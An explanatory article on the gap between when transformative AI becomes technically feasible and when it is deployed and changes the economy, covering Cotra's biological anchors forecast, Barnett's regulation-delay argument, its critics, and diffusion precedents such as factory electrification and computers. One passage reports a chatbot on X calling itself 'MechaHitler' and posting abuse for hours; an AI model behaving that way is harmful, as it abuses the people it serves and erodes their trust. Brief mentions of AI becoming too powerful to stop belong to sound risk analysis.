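# Public backlash, regulation and slow adoption as causes of delay between feasible and deployed transformative AI

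## What technical forecasts of transformative AI date, and what they leave out

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. For decades, forecasters have mostly estimated when somebody could build a powerful enough system. The upheaval itself could come years later, though readers often treat the two dates as the same. Laws might forbid the system's most valuable uses, customers might not trust it, or firms might not yet have reorganized their work around it. How much delay these obstacles would add is disputed.

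The term "transformative AI" describes an effect, whatever kind of machine causes it. In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI, quantified that effect as economic growth ten times faster than today's. The economy would double every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five, growing about 32% a year instead of just under 3%. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the more familiar term, usually means a program that can do whatever a human can do, about as well. A system could meet that description and change little if nobody used it.

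### Five dates

A forecast may concern any of five events, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

1. The feasible training date is the first date at which some developer could afford and manage to train a model capable of transformative effects. (Training is the long run of computation in which a model adjusts itself by trial and error over a vast number of examples.)
2. The training date is when a developer actually finishes such a model.
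3. The release date is when people outside the developer can use it.
4. The diffusion date is when most of those who could use it do. Diffusion means the spread of a technology from its first users to most of its possible ones.
5. The impact date is when the economy has visibly changed, in growth figures for instance.

These dates need not follow the numbered order. Deployment means putting a trained system to use anywhere. Internal deployment means use by the system's own developer, including for AI research, and it can start well before release or go on without one. The impact date could also come before the diffusion date if a few heavy users did enough with the technology.

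### How the biological anchors model works

A technical forecast estimates AI progress from computing power, algorithms, spending or measured capability, with no term for political or social reaction. The most influential example is Cotra's 2020 draft, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*. She posted it for comment in *Draft report on AI timelines*, warning that its numbers were "very much in flux" and did not express her employer's view.

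Forecasts in this tradition from the 1990s predicted when a computer as powerful as the human brain would become cheap. Cotra thought this left out the greater expense of finding the program to run on it. She therefore began by estimating how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. She assumed that the brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, reasoning that each synapse fires about once a second and does the equivalent of one to ten FLOP each time. She then guessed that a transformative model would have to be ten times larger, because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones.

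How much training such a model needs depends heavily on what Cotra called the effective horizon length: how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. For a system predicting the next word the answer comes at once. For one learning the game StarCraft it comes after ten minutes or so, and for an animal under natural selection it takes years. Not knowing which case applies, she spread her bets over six "anchors". Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 explainer from a research group that tracks trends in computing, gives the medians below; the weights are those of Cotra's draft:

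| Anchor | Basis for the training estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like computation, with as many adjustable values as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
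| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. Cotra told Filan that the combined estimate spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

The other half of the model is economic. Training is feasible in year Y if

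R ÷ A(Y) ≤ S(Y) × H(Y)

where R is the computation needed with 2020 algorithms, A(Y) is the factor by which better algorithms have since reduced it, S(Y) is the most that any developer would spend on a single training run, and H(Y) is the number of operations a dollar buys. Cotra had algorithms halving the requirement every two to three years and the price of computation halving every two and a half. Spending would double every two years after 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP. Since R is a spread of possibilities, each year gets a probability, and the forecast is simply the curve these probabilities trace. It reached 10% in 2031, 50% in 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

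### What affordability stands in for

Cotra was open about using the date at which the computation becomes affordable as a proxy for the date at which transformative AI arrives. She told Filan that a transformative model is one that would cause the transition if many copies of it were in use everywhere, so her definition assumes that the model has been widely deployed. The definition of transformative AI concerns the impact date, but the calculation gives something close to the feasible training date.

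Cotra did discuss reasons a model might arrive later than the date when developers could afford to train it. They might lack the necessary data or simulated environments. Filan asked whether the computation itself might also cause a long delay, since 10³⁰ operations would take centuries on a machine that does 10²⁰ per second. Cotra had not looked into this much. She suspected the delay would be short, because developers can often process many training examples in parallel, but allowed that it might stretch the late end of her distribution. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a 2021 lay summary, Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive Holden Karnofsky identified the underlying assumption that computing power is the bottleneck. He listed hiring researchers, running experiments and setting up the trial-and-error process as needs that buying chips does not meet.

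Nearly all of these are obstacles to getting a trained model. Politics enters Cotra's report in two places. According to Epoch AI, she thought her near-term probabilities were too high because of unforeseen bottlenecks, such as regulation, and her long-term ones too low because researchers would by then have found cheaper routes. She also left out exogenous events that might halt the normal course of AI research. She guessed that the reasons for earlier and later arrival roughly cancelled out at the median. The report therefore acknowledges regulatory delay but doesn't estimate its length, and it has no separate term for the time between a finished model and a changed economy.

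### The 2022 revision, and how the inputs have held up

Two years later Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The largest reason was that she lowered the bar for transformative AI. She had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, but now thought a model that could automate most machine learning research and engineering would be enough, since such systems could speed up the work on their successors. This matters for arguments about delay because the decisive use of AI would then be inside the developer, where it needs no customers. One of her updates pointed to a later date. She was somewhat surprised at how little commercial use language models had found by 2022, and took it as a sign that either they were less impressive than they had seemed or turning a capable model into economic impact was harder than she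 had believed.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog review from February 2026, credits Cotra with forecasting the growth in spending and the fall in the price of computation fairly well, and with betting correctly that progress would come from scale and would be smooth enough to measure. The large error in her model was the rate at which algorithms improve, which it put at about 30% a year, while the later estimate is about 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed score halved every 16 months, and had then lowered the rate further because she expected a transformative task to be harder to optimise for. Later research found that the apparent rate varies tenfold between easy and hard tasks, with hard ones improving faster. Even the unadjusted study implied only about 68% a year, so her adjustment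 explains just part of the error.

Small differences in annual growth rates can shift a forecast by many years. Astral Codex Ten estimates that effective computation (raw computation multiplied by the gain from algorithms) grows 10.7-fold a year. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published a successor to her model in 2023, expected 3.6-fold. Closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the slower rate and under 12 at the faster. (Cotra's own rates for the years after 2025 multiply out to only around 2.5-fold; she expected a burst of spending before then.) Davidson's model, which lets AI speed up AI research, had a median of 2043. When the analyst John Crox reran it in 2025 with measured inputs, the result was 2030.

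Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounted at the time that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method and expected AI sooner. He argued that if the existing approach was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one first. The better approach has not appeared, but his view that 2050 was too late now looks sound. The 2030 figure has better inputs and agrees with the current mood, but it remains unconfirmed because no transformative model exists to check it against. The audit also does not cover how soon economic change would follow such a model. It does show that a single technical input can shift the feasible training date by more than a decade, which is as much as many of the delays that people propose to add to it.

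### Current forecasts and their conditions

In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten put current forecasts for AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, with later dates coming from people who expect the present approach to AI to fail. Part of the spread comes from forecasters predicting different events, even if a newspaper might describe them in the same words. Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, has one question about a "weakly general" AI and another about the first general AI system, and its forecasters expect the weaker system sooner. Neither question covers when economic growth will speed up.

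Forecasts also come with different conditions. Some assume that nothing such as regulation or a coordinated slowdown intervenes. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, conditions its 2026 forecasts on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. Other forecasts assume that the event happens at all. For instance, if a panel gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving this century, and its median date is 2060 assuming that it does, then the panel's overall chance of AGI by 2060 is 35%, and its unconditional median must be later.

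A forecaster can consistently hold a conditional and an unconditional forecast that differ by years. In an invented example, she thinks that, if nothing interferes, the chance of a transformative model is 20% by 2028, 50% by 2032, 70% by 2036 and 80% by 2040. She also thinks there is a 50% chance that governments will impose an eight-year delay. Her unconditional chance for 2036 is then half of 70% plus half of 20%, or 45%, and for 2040 it is half of 80% plus half of 50%, or 65%. Her conditional median is 2032 and her unconditional median is about 2037. The 2032 date becomes misleading when someone quotes it without "if nothing interferes". It is hard to say how often this happens, but people usually quote Cotra's 2052 date without its conditions.

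### Where delay could come from

Public backlash and regulation are the most visible possible causes of delay. Backlash is organised or electoral opposition that burdens those who build or use a technology. Regulatory delay is the time added when a law, permit requirement, court or regulator forbids, suspends or slows a use that is technically ready. The strictest form of regulation is approval before sale, which makes it illegal to sell a product until a regulator has accepted evidence of its safety. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, has tried to estimate how many years regulation might delay AI.

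Deployment may also be delayed because people do not trust a system enough. They may doubt its alignment, meaning that it pursues what its developers and users intend even when nobody is watching. It may also fall short of a reliability requirement, which is the level of demonstrated dependability that users, insurers, regulators or developers demand before a system is used. This delay would vary greatly between uses, because a tool that drafts advertisements can be wrong fairly often and still pay for itself, but one that runs a power grid cannot.

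Deployment friction is delay caused by cost, retraining, reorganisation, integration and equipment rather than by opposition to the technology. A hospital that wants an AI system, has permission to use it and believes it works must still connect the system to its records, train staff and decide who does what once it is in use.

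## The argument for added delay and the objections to it

In a 2021 essay, Matthew Barnett gave three reasons to expect long AI timelines. The first was that new technologies usually take decades to spread. The second was that people were overestimating how far recent progress in AI would carry over to other tasks, much as researchers in the 1950s and 1960s had thought that solving chess would solve many other problems. The third was that governments would regulate AI, as they had regulated nuclear power. Barnett found it hard to see transformative AI arriving within 50 years, and thought these obstacles would add a few decades even to some of the more optimistic versions of Cotra's model.

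The argument has four premises:

1. A technical forecast gives something close to the feasible training date.
2. Most of the economy cannot use a model on that date. Reorganisation, proof of reliability and alignment, and legal permission have to come first.
3. These steps took years with earlier technologies, and they will take years with AI.
4. The forecasts have not already allowed for that time.

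If all four hold, wide economic use will come years after the date in the forecast. Critics mostly dispute the last two. Barnett told them he relied on the fourth because he had seen few forecasters discuss these obstacles. But if a forecaster has already made some allowance for regulation, as Cotra had, adding the whole delay counts part of it twice.

Barnett's second reason changed most under criticism. About two years later he said that he no longer agreed with parts of it, and he defended a version based on trust. He argued that a large company will not appoint an AI chief executive just because a language model can act like one. It will wait until it is confident that the system is reliable and aligned. That could take a long time, because people have vast experience of how dependable humans are and very little of how dependable AI is. When he made this revision, Barnett thought an AI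 might do something that looked much like a chief executive's job within about five years. On this view, the reliability requirement can delay the use of a system that already does the work as well as a person.

### Barnett's smaller estimate

In December 2022 Barnett cut his estimate of regulatory delay from 20 years to between 3 and 10. In *Updating my AI timelines* he wrote that he still thought other forecasters underrated regulation, but had become less confident about how long the delays would last. He cited no new evidence about regulation. His stated reasons were mostly technical: ChatGPT had persuaded him that language models could learn to reason over long sequences, he had underestimated how quickly companies might raise their training budgets to between $10 billion and $100 billion, and a forecasting model he had built gave a median of 2037. These are reasons to expect a capable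 model sooner, but they provide little evidence of how long a legislature would delay it, so the range of 3 to 10 years is best treated as a considered guess.

His overall median became 2047, and the single most likely date was around 2035, for the first year in which world output grows by more than 30% or an event of similar importance. He would bet weakly on a date before 2039 if nobody coordinated a delay, no unrelated catastrophe struck and his picture was not fundamentally wrong (he gave a 15% chance that it was). The difference between 2039 and 2047 therefore reflects all of these possibilities, not only regulation.

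### What would bring the delay about

People who expect regulation to slow AI disagree about what would prompt it. Trevor Klee addressed the question in his entry to a prize competition run by the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that put the chance of AGI by January 2043 at 20% on technical grounds alone. He argued that systems well short of AGI would come first, and that one of them would cause a publicised accident or take part in a frightening military action. He expected the resulting rules to set AGI back by decades, as he believes Three Mile Island did to American nuclear power.

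In one of Klee's scenarios, a school's automated security system does not lift a lockdown during a shooting, and parents demand a human override, a demand that is eventually extended to all AI. In another, a drug cartel uses AI to design new forms of methamphetamine, and the US Drug Enforcement Administration responds with rules that add months of paperwork to even routine AI development. Klee expected each such episode to make development more expensive, until a new model cost as much to bring out as a new drug, but he did not think any single one would end AI development. He put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 2%, but only "for the sake of this contest", and said he did not understand how anyone could attach an exact probability to such a thing.

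Some publicised mishaps pass without much consequence. In 2025 the chatbot built into X called itself "MechaHitler" and spent hours posting abuse. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* recounts that the company took it down briefly and put it back, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks only an event that frightened people as much as the attacks of September 2001 or the arrival of COVID-19 would have much consequence. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), he gives a 50% chance of such an event before AI becomes too powerful for humans to stop. Companies and newspapers can dismiss anything much smaller, such as a car crash, as an ordinary bug. If he is right, several of Klee's scenarios are too mild to produce delays of decades.

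*Protectionism will Slow the Deployment of AI*, a LessWrong post written after ChatGPT's release, describes how regulation could come about without an AI accident. Lawyers, doctors, journalists and managers could now try at home the technology that might replace them. They come from the same class as civil servants, legislators and political donors, so governments tend to listen to them. They might ask for bans on AI in particular professions, more occupational licensing, or liability for developers, and they could cite patient safety or child protection instead of their own jobs.

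One reader objected that lawyers can defeat an innovation that hurts only lawyers because they care about it most, but that AI would benefit nearly everyone, including many of the people whose jobs it threatens. Large technology companies would also need only one ally among the Senate, the House, the presidency, the courts and the bureaucracy to block a serious federal law. The reply was that agencies can stretch their existing powers, as one did when it halted evictions during the pandemic. This is a reasonable account of how a delay could start, but a weaker one of how long it would last, because companies can challenge an agency in court. The large developers might also accept licences in exchange for quietly agreeing not to sell products that replace lawyers, which would slow use in the protected professions but leave research largely unaffected.

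In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, Anton Leicht suggests that the length of the delay depends on how fast AI improves, because three kinds of friction grow with faster progress. A developer that suddenly gains many customers has to hire marketing, legal and support staff, and may lose the culture that made it inventive. It also has to divide a limited stock of chips between research and customers. Chip factories and power supplies take years to build, so the supply in any year is largely fixed well beforehand. If AI agents can work coherently for twice as long and people use them twice as much, demand for computation quadruples. Even if costs fell threefold over the same period, demand would still be a third higher than before.

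Leicht's third friction is backlash. He contrasts the sudden mechanisation of weaving, which provoked violent uprisings, with the mechanisation of farming, which was slow enough for people to move to the cities and find other work. He declines to estimate how many years these frictions add. If his mechanism is real, no single estimate would suit every forecast, because a forecast with a very early training date should include a longer delay than one with a late date.

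Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect delay even without a backlash. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they distinguish invention (new AI methods), innovation (products built with them), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the distinction with a new language model, a legal research tool that runs on it, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool.

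Narayanan and Kapoor argue that progress is limited in speed at every stage. New methods may spread slowly because researchers concentrate on popular ideas. Products face what they call the capability-reliability gap, the difference between being able to do a task and doing it dependably. The game-playing program AlphaZero could improve by playing itself for a few hours, since losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely put large numbers of unproven cars on the road. Much of a firm's knowledge is unwritten, so a system may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each company.

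Adoption is slowest where mistakes are serious. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. To show why users are wary, they cite a tool that Epic, a medical software company, sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting sepsis from its treatment.

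The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor have looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI is adopted. There may still be no good sepsis predictor, but the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for a hospital committee. This is good evidence that people can adopt a general tool without their institutions, but it gives little reason to think that hospitals will soon let AI decide anything, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still makes the decision and takes the blame. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, objects that slow adoption is evidence about institutions and not about the technology they are adopting. But it grants that Narayanan and Kapoor might be completely right about diffusion, and the impact date depends on how fast institutions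 adopt AI.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Barnett's critics pointed out that his reasons apply to nearly any technology, including smartphones and reusable rockets, and that nobody would add 50 years to those. Someone could also have made the same argument about AI 40 years earlier, which would leave only ten years now. Barnett replied that he was adding considerations others had left out, not weighing everything on both sides.

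The objection seriously weakens the figure of 50 years, which did not follow from the three reasons. It does less to weaken the broader claim that deployment will lag behind feasibility. Smartphones also took some years to spread, and a forecast that dated their effects to the first working prototype would have been too early. To address the objection, forecasters need a way to tell quick cases from slow ones. Barnett was surprised when a critic showed him a chart in which newer technologies spread faster than older ones, and he changed his view somewhat.

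### Can AI manage its own adoption?

Ordinary technologies need people who know how to use them and choose to do so, but a system that did every part of a human job better and more cheaply might not need either. One of Barnett's critics compared it to a brilliant immigrant, who finds work within weeks without employers having to redesign their offices. It could also start its own companies. Alexander adds that such a system could do much of the work of adoption. Firms adopting computers had to hire technicians and security experts, whereas a firm adopting AGI could let it connect itself to the company's records and train the staff.

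Defenders of the delay argument answer that less capable systems will come first and will still need a good deal of help. But firms would then have time to adapt before better systems arrived, which could shorten the delay. Many valuable jobs also need equipment. One defender estimated how much an AGI could do without new machinery, using remote work as a guide. Americans worked remotely for 5.8 days a month in 2020, so if AI took over all of that work within a year, output might rise by about 29%, only just enough to count as transformative on a common definition. The estimate assumes that the AI does no more work than the people it replaces, which makes it too low, but it also counts a good deal of time spent teaching children at home, which makes it too high.

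The objection is weaker where AI needs permission, since even a brilliant immigrant cannot practise medicine without a licence. Leicht accepts that people can bypass the usual channels when the stakes are low, for example by generating a picture instead of hiring a designer. When large sums of money or people's health are at stake, he expects them to want an institution they trust, and such institutions move slowly. Self-managed adoption would therefore greatly reduce deployment friction but leave much of the regulatory delay in place.

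### Can governments slow research as well as products?

Another objection is that the work that matters takes place inside laboratories. Politicians get angry about the algorithms a company uses on the public, but much less about what its engineers test internally. Regulators would also struggle to stop people from publishing papers or sharing code, since researchers could relabel AI work as mathematics.

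The usual reply is that governments could regulate chips, because the most advanced ones come from factories that cost billions of dollars and are easy to find. In the discussion beneath *Updating my AI timelines*, one participant saw a more than 10% chance of drastic controls that would leave the largest developers with under 1% of the computation they would otherwise have had. Another doubted that gentler measures would do much, because effective computation was growing so fast that even a worldwide tax that doubled the price of AI chips might add only months of delay.

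A simple calculation shows why. If a control divides effective computation by k, and effective computation then keeps growing g-fold a year, developers get back to where they would have been after

delay in years = ln k ÷ ln g

The reviews of Cotra's model give two growth rates, 10.7-fold a year as measured and 3.6-fold as she and Davidson expected. At those rates, a tax that halves what developers can buy delays them by three and a half to six and a half months, and a 99% cut delays them by two to three and a half years. The formula assumes that growth then continues at the old rate, but a shortage of chips would also mean fewer experiments, and so slower progress in algorithms. Still, even a very large single cut in supply would cause a delay well short of Klee's decades. To cause delays that long, governments would have to hold down the growth rate itself for many years.

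Regulating products could slow research indirectly, by cutting off the money that pays for it. Leicht thinks developers could not stop releasing their systems and carry on in private, because they will soon be asking for investments worth a sizable share of a large country's GDP, and investors will want to see results in the world. The AI Futures Project gives more weight to how few obstacles internal deployment faces. Laboratories are subject to few rules, know better than anyone how to use the latest models, and already use them.

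*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) compares the two outlooks. Members of the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* depicts very rapid progress, expect a sharp acceleration around the time that AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual gains from year to year. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* raises the underlying question of whether AGI can be developed in isolation from the real world. Restricting use also slows development if better systems need experience that comes only from real use, but mostly does not if researchers can build them with chips and code alone.

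### Would countries that delay fall behind?

Barnett's critics argued that competition would leave regulators no real choice. A country with an AI that could drive would save the wages of several million people, so they argued that any country that forbade it would become uncompetitive and any firm that held back would go bankrupt. In one critic's example, Australia allows self-replicating factories, China bans them, and Australian industry overtakes Chinese industry within five to ten years.

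A defender of Barnett's argument pointed out that if that were generally true, overregulation would not exist anywhere. The people who write the rules do not lose money when the rules are too strict. He gave nuclear power as an example, saying that every country had passed up a large saving. The critic denied that the saving was large, and they never settled the disagreement.

Klee expects China to restrict AI for reasons of its own. If Western officials publicly worried that AI could become a rival source of power, Chinese officials would notice, and they have often sacrificed growth to keep control, as in the crackdown on their own technology companies. Alexander gives about a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause before AI becomes unstoppable. Others believe that holding AI back for long would require something close to a world police state. *Muddling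 Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that this is too dramatic and that a duller future is more likely, in which regulation stifles one field while the rest of society carries on.

The competition objection seems strong for weapons and internationally traded goods, but it is much weaker for local services. If one country's doctors keep AI out of their practices, their patients pay more and wait longer, but few will go abroad for a check-up. Governments tolerate higher prices and longer waits like these for a long time. Fear of a rival is also a reason to continue research while keeping limits on ordinary civilian use.

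### How many years?

Several of Barnett's critics accepted that delay was likely and disputed only its size. One suggested adding about five years to whatever date a person would otherwise give, instead of stretching the timeline to 50 years. Another would move Cotra's estimates back by around five years for slow deployment and regulation, but noted that she had already moved them back somewhat. Barnett's later range of 3 to 10 years includes both figures. This agreement carries some weight because their initial estimates were decades apart, but they had been reading one another, and none of them had measured a delay.

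Alexander has given the most explicit estimate. He defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. His "diffusion gap" runs from that point until AI actually does half of those jobs. He gives a 25% chance that the gap will be less than three years and a 50% chance that it will be less than ten. The personal computer took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. AI has so far spread faster than the computer by nearly every measure he considers, so he halves the 20 years to ten.

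He thinks the gap could be shorter because AI could organise its own spread, and that this consideration dominates once AI becomes superintelligent. He thinks it could be longer because of regulation, which accounts for much of the probability he gives to a gap of more than three years and nearly all of the probability he gives to one of more than ten. Even so, he notes that regulation has delayed Waymo's driverless taxis by only about five years. Some jobs need no government approval, and he expects success in those to win over regulators elsewhere.

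The estimate covers only knowledge work, which leaves out factories, farms and building sites. Alexander also assumes no international pause on AI research and no catastrophe such as nuclear war. He thinks a pause is fairly likely and that a good one could delay AI by 20 to 50 years, so without those assumptions his forecast for wide use must be later than these numbers.

### Later use and later danger

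Barnett distinguished a delay in AI's economic effects from a delay in its dangers. He wrote in 2022 that AI could probably be highly competent, general and dangerous well before it could push economic growth above 30% a year. A participant in the discussion that followed went further, and thought regulation would substantially delay broad deployment but hardly affect when AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Most of the economy might still run on human labour when AI becomes capable of causing one.

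Alexander's estimates have the same implication. His median estimate is that about four years will pass between AGI and systems that are obviously better than the greatest human experts in nearly every field. He expects diffusion to take ten years, so by his estimates superhuman AI will probably exist before human-level AI has finished spreading.

The causes of delay therefore differ in what they delay:

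| Cause | Effect on wide economic use | Effect on capability inside a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Professional bans, licensing and liability | Direct delay | Little, unless lost sales reduce investment |
| Slow reorganisation and distrust within firms | Direct delay | Little, unless progress depends on feedback from use |
| Limits on chips or training | Delay | Direct delay |
| Customers' demand for scarce chips | None of its own, since it comes from heavy use | Delay, because less computation is left for research |

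Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute such a clean division, because they hold that the risks of AI, like its benefits, come mainly from deployment, so slow diffusion gives society time to deal with both. The AI Futures Project answers that the users who matter most are the laboratories themselves, governments and the armed forces, and that none of them has to wait for the rest of the economy. The two sides hardly engage with each other on military AI. Narayanan and Kapoor leave it out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics, while the AI Futures Project points to $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed with four AI developers in 2025.

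## Electric factories, computers and AI at work: delay without opposition

To judge how many years a backlash or a regulator delays a technology, we need to know how long it would have taken to spread anyway. The electric motor is a good first case because factory owners were free to buy it, and most of the arguments about it were between engineers, over cost. The economic historian Paul David, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), compared it with the computer to explain why rapid innovation was producing such disappointing productivity gains.

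### Forty years to replace steam

A typical American factory of 1880 had one steam engine or water wheel. It turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and belts carried the motion to the machines. Warren Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) describes the drawbacks. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whether or not that suited the work.

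Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. The table combines Devine's figures with David's estimate for 1889. That estimate comes from *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), a later restatement of his argument.

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
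|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | about half | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 12% in the ten years to 1919 and by 72% in the ten years after.

Many early buyers replaced one big engine with one big motor and changed nothing else. A textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, put its motors in the basement beside the engines they replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Keeping the shafts and belts made some sense, because the owners had already paid for them, their mechanics understood them, and only the power source had to change. Putting a motor on every machine would have required five to seven times as much motor capacity, since each motor has to cover its own machine's peak load, while a shared motor only has to cover the average load of a group. During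 the 1890s most engineers advised against individual motors for all but the largest machines.

The benefits salesmen promised were also small. In a halfway arrangement, one motor drove a short shaft serving a group of machines. This typically saved 20 to 25% of the coal, but fuel was only 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so the saving came to less than 1% of total costs. Owners discovered the larger benefits after they had bought the motors. With no shafts overhead, they could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes anywhere in the building and build lighter roofs. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

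In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports that output often rose by 20 or 30%, sometimes more, after factories electrified, with the same machines, floor space and workers. The typical gain was probably smaller, because the reports came from manufacturers who had chosen to electrify and were pleased with the result. Even if every factory in the country had converted during the 1920s and gained 30%, that would account for less than half of the decade's rise in output per hour. David found that the surge was strongly associated with the spread of motors on individual machines, but manufacturers were also mechanising the handling of materials at the time, and the two changes reinforced each other.

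Owners' hesitation does not account for the whole forty years. David dates the main technical components of a general electricity supply to 1902 or 1903. The real price of power fell by only 1.3% a year in the decade before that, 6.8% a year in the decade after, and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Counting from 1903, electricity took less than twenty years to account for half of factory power.

Firms building from scratch did not have to wait even that long. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with shops in six separate wings, a layout that would have been very awkward to drive from a central shaft. At the other extreme, a shoe factory in Maine was still turning its line shafts with electric motors in 1962, so the average is a poor guide to either factory.

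### Why the gains come late

David also argued that a technology that cuts costs should add most to productivity growth only after half of its potential users have adopted it. A simple version of the algebra shows why. Suppose that adopters cut their costs by a fraction s, and that a share f of producers have adopted. Average cost is then 1 − sf, where cost without the technology is 1, and productivity grows at the rate

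g = s × f′ ÷ (1 − sf)

where f′ is the speed at which f is rising. On the usual S-shaped curve of adoption, f′ is greatest when f is one half. The denominator is still shrinking at that point, so g reaches its peak slightly later. For a cost saving of 20% the peak comes at about 53%.

American factories passed the halfway mark in electrification around 1920, just as productivity took off. David used this history to argue that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but he warned against using it to forecast how computers would spread. Two technologies can follow similar curves by coincidence, and he thought the path ahead would depend on private and public decisions that nobody had yet made.

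### Computers, which needed no new buildings

Computers are a closer precedent for AI than electric factories are, because an office can install them without rebuilding. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Computers then provided only a small share of the services that American businesses got from their equipment, though it rose from 0.56% in 1979 to 4.9% in 1985 and 18.4% in 1992. David estimated that computers had spread through the economy by the late 1980s about as far as electrification had spread through manufacturing by the start of the century. Output per hour grew by only 0.83% a year from 1988 to 1996, more than two percentage points below its rate in the 1950s and 1960s. Growth picked up after 1997, about 26 years after the first microprocessor.

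David attributed much of this to the way firms installed computers. They bought personal computers while still paying for their mainframes, and often used the new machines as terminals for the old ones. They also started with the uses that required the least reorganisation. Factories had done something similar when they added electric motors but kept much of the shafting.

Other economists gave different explanations. Daniel Sichel calculated that computers and software were too small a part of the economy to matter much, and had added only about 0.26 percentage points a year to growth between 1987 and 1993. Official statistics also missed some improvements in service, such as all-night airline booking lines. David accepted this, but thought that Sichel's point did not explain why productivity growth had collapsed. If Sichel was right, though, part of the delay was the time it took to buy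 enough computers, and reorganisation explains less of it.

### Fifteen technologies in 166 countries

The evidence so far comes from two technologies in one country, but Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries. It estimates that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. The data run from 1820 to 2003 and include ships, railways, cars, aircraft, telephones, electricity, steelmaking, medical scanners, personal computers and the internet. In a 2008 draft, the average was 47 years and the median 35.

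The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country. Comin and Hobijn inferred the date of adoption from the shape of later growth. In their model, the amount of a technology in use (on a logarithmic scale) includes a term proportional to

ln(t − T), with T = v + D

where t is the current year, T the year of adoption, v the year of invention and D the lag. This term rises steeply just after T and then flattens. If a country's curve is still flattening quickly in some year, after allowing for national income, it must have adopted the technology recently. Counting from the first American steamboat patent in 1788, they estimated that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

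The method does not always work. For 394 of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology with enough data, it estimated an adoption date more than ten years before the technology existed. Comin and Hobijn discarded these estimates and a much smaller number of imprecise ones, and based their results on the rest, about two thirds.

Adoption lags fell by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. Some of this decline could be an artefact, because the data end in 2003 and so cannot include a 50-year lag for a technology invented in the 1970s. But the trend was almost as steep among technologies invented before 1950, where the cut-off matters much less, so most of it is probably real. The trend cannot continue indefinitely, though.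 The estimated lag for the internet in Hong Kong was seven years, which at 4.3 years a decade would fall to zero for a technology invented about 16 years later.

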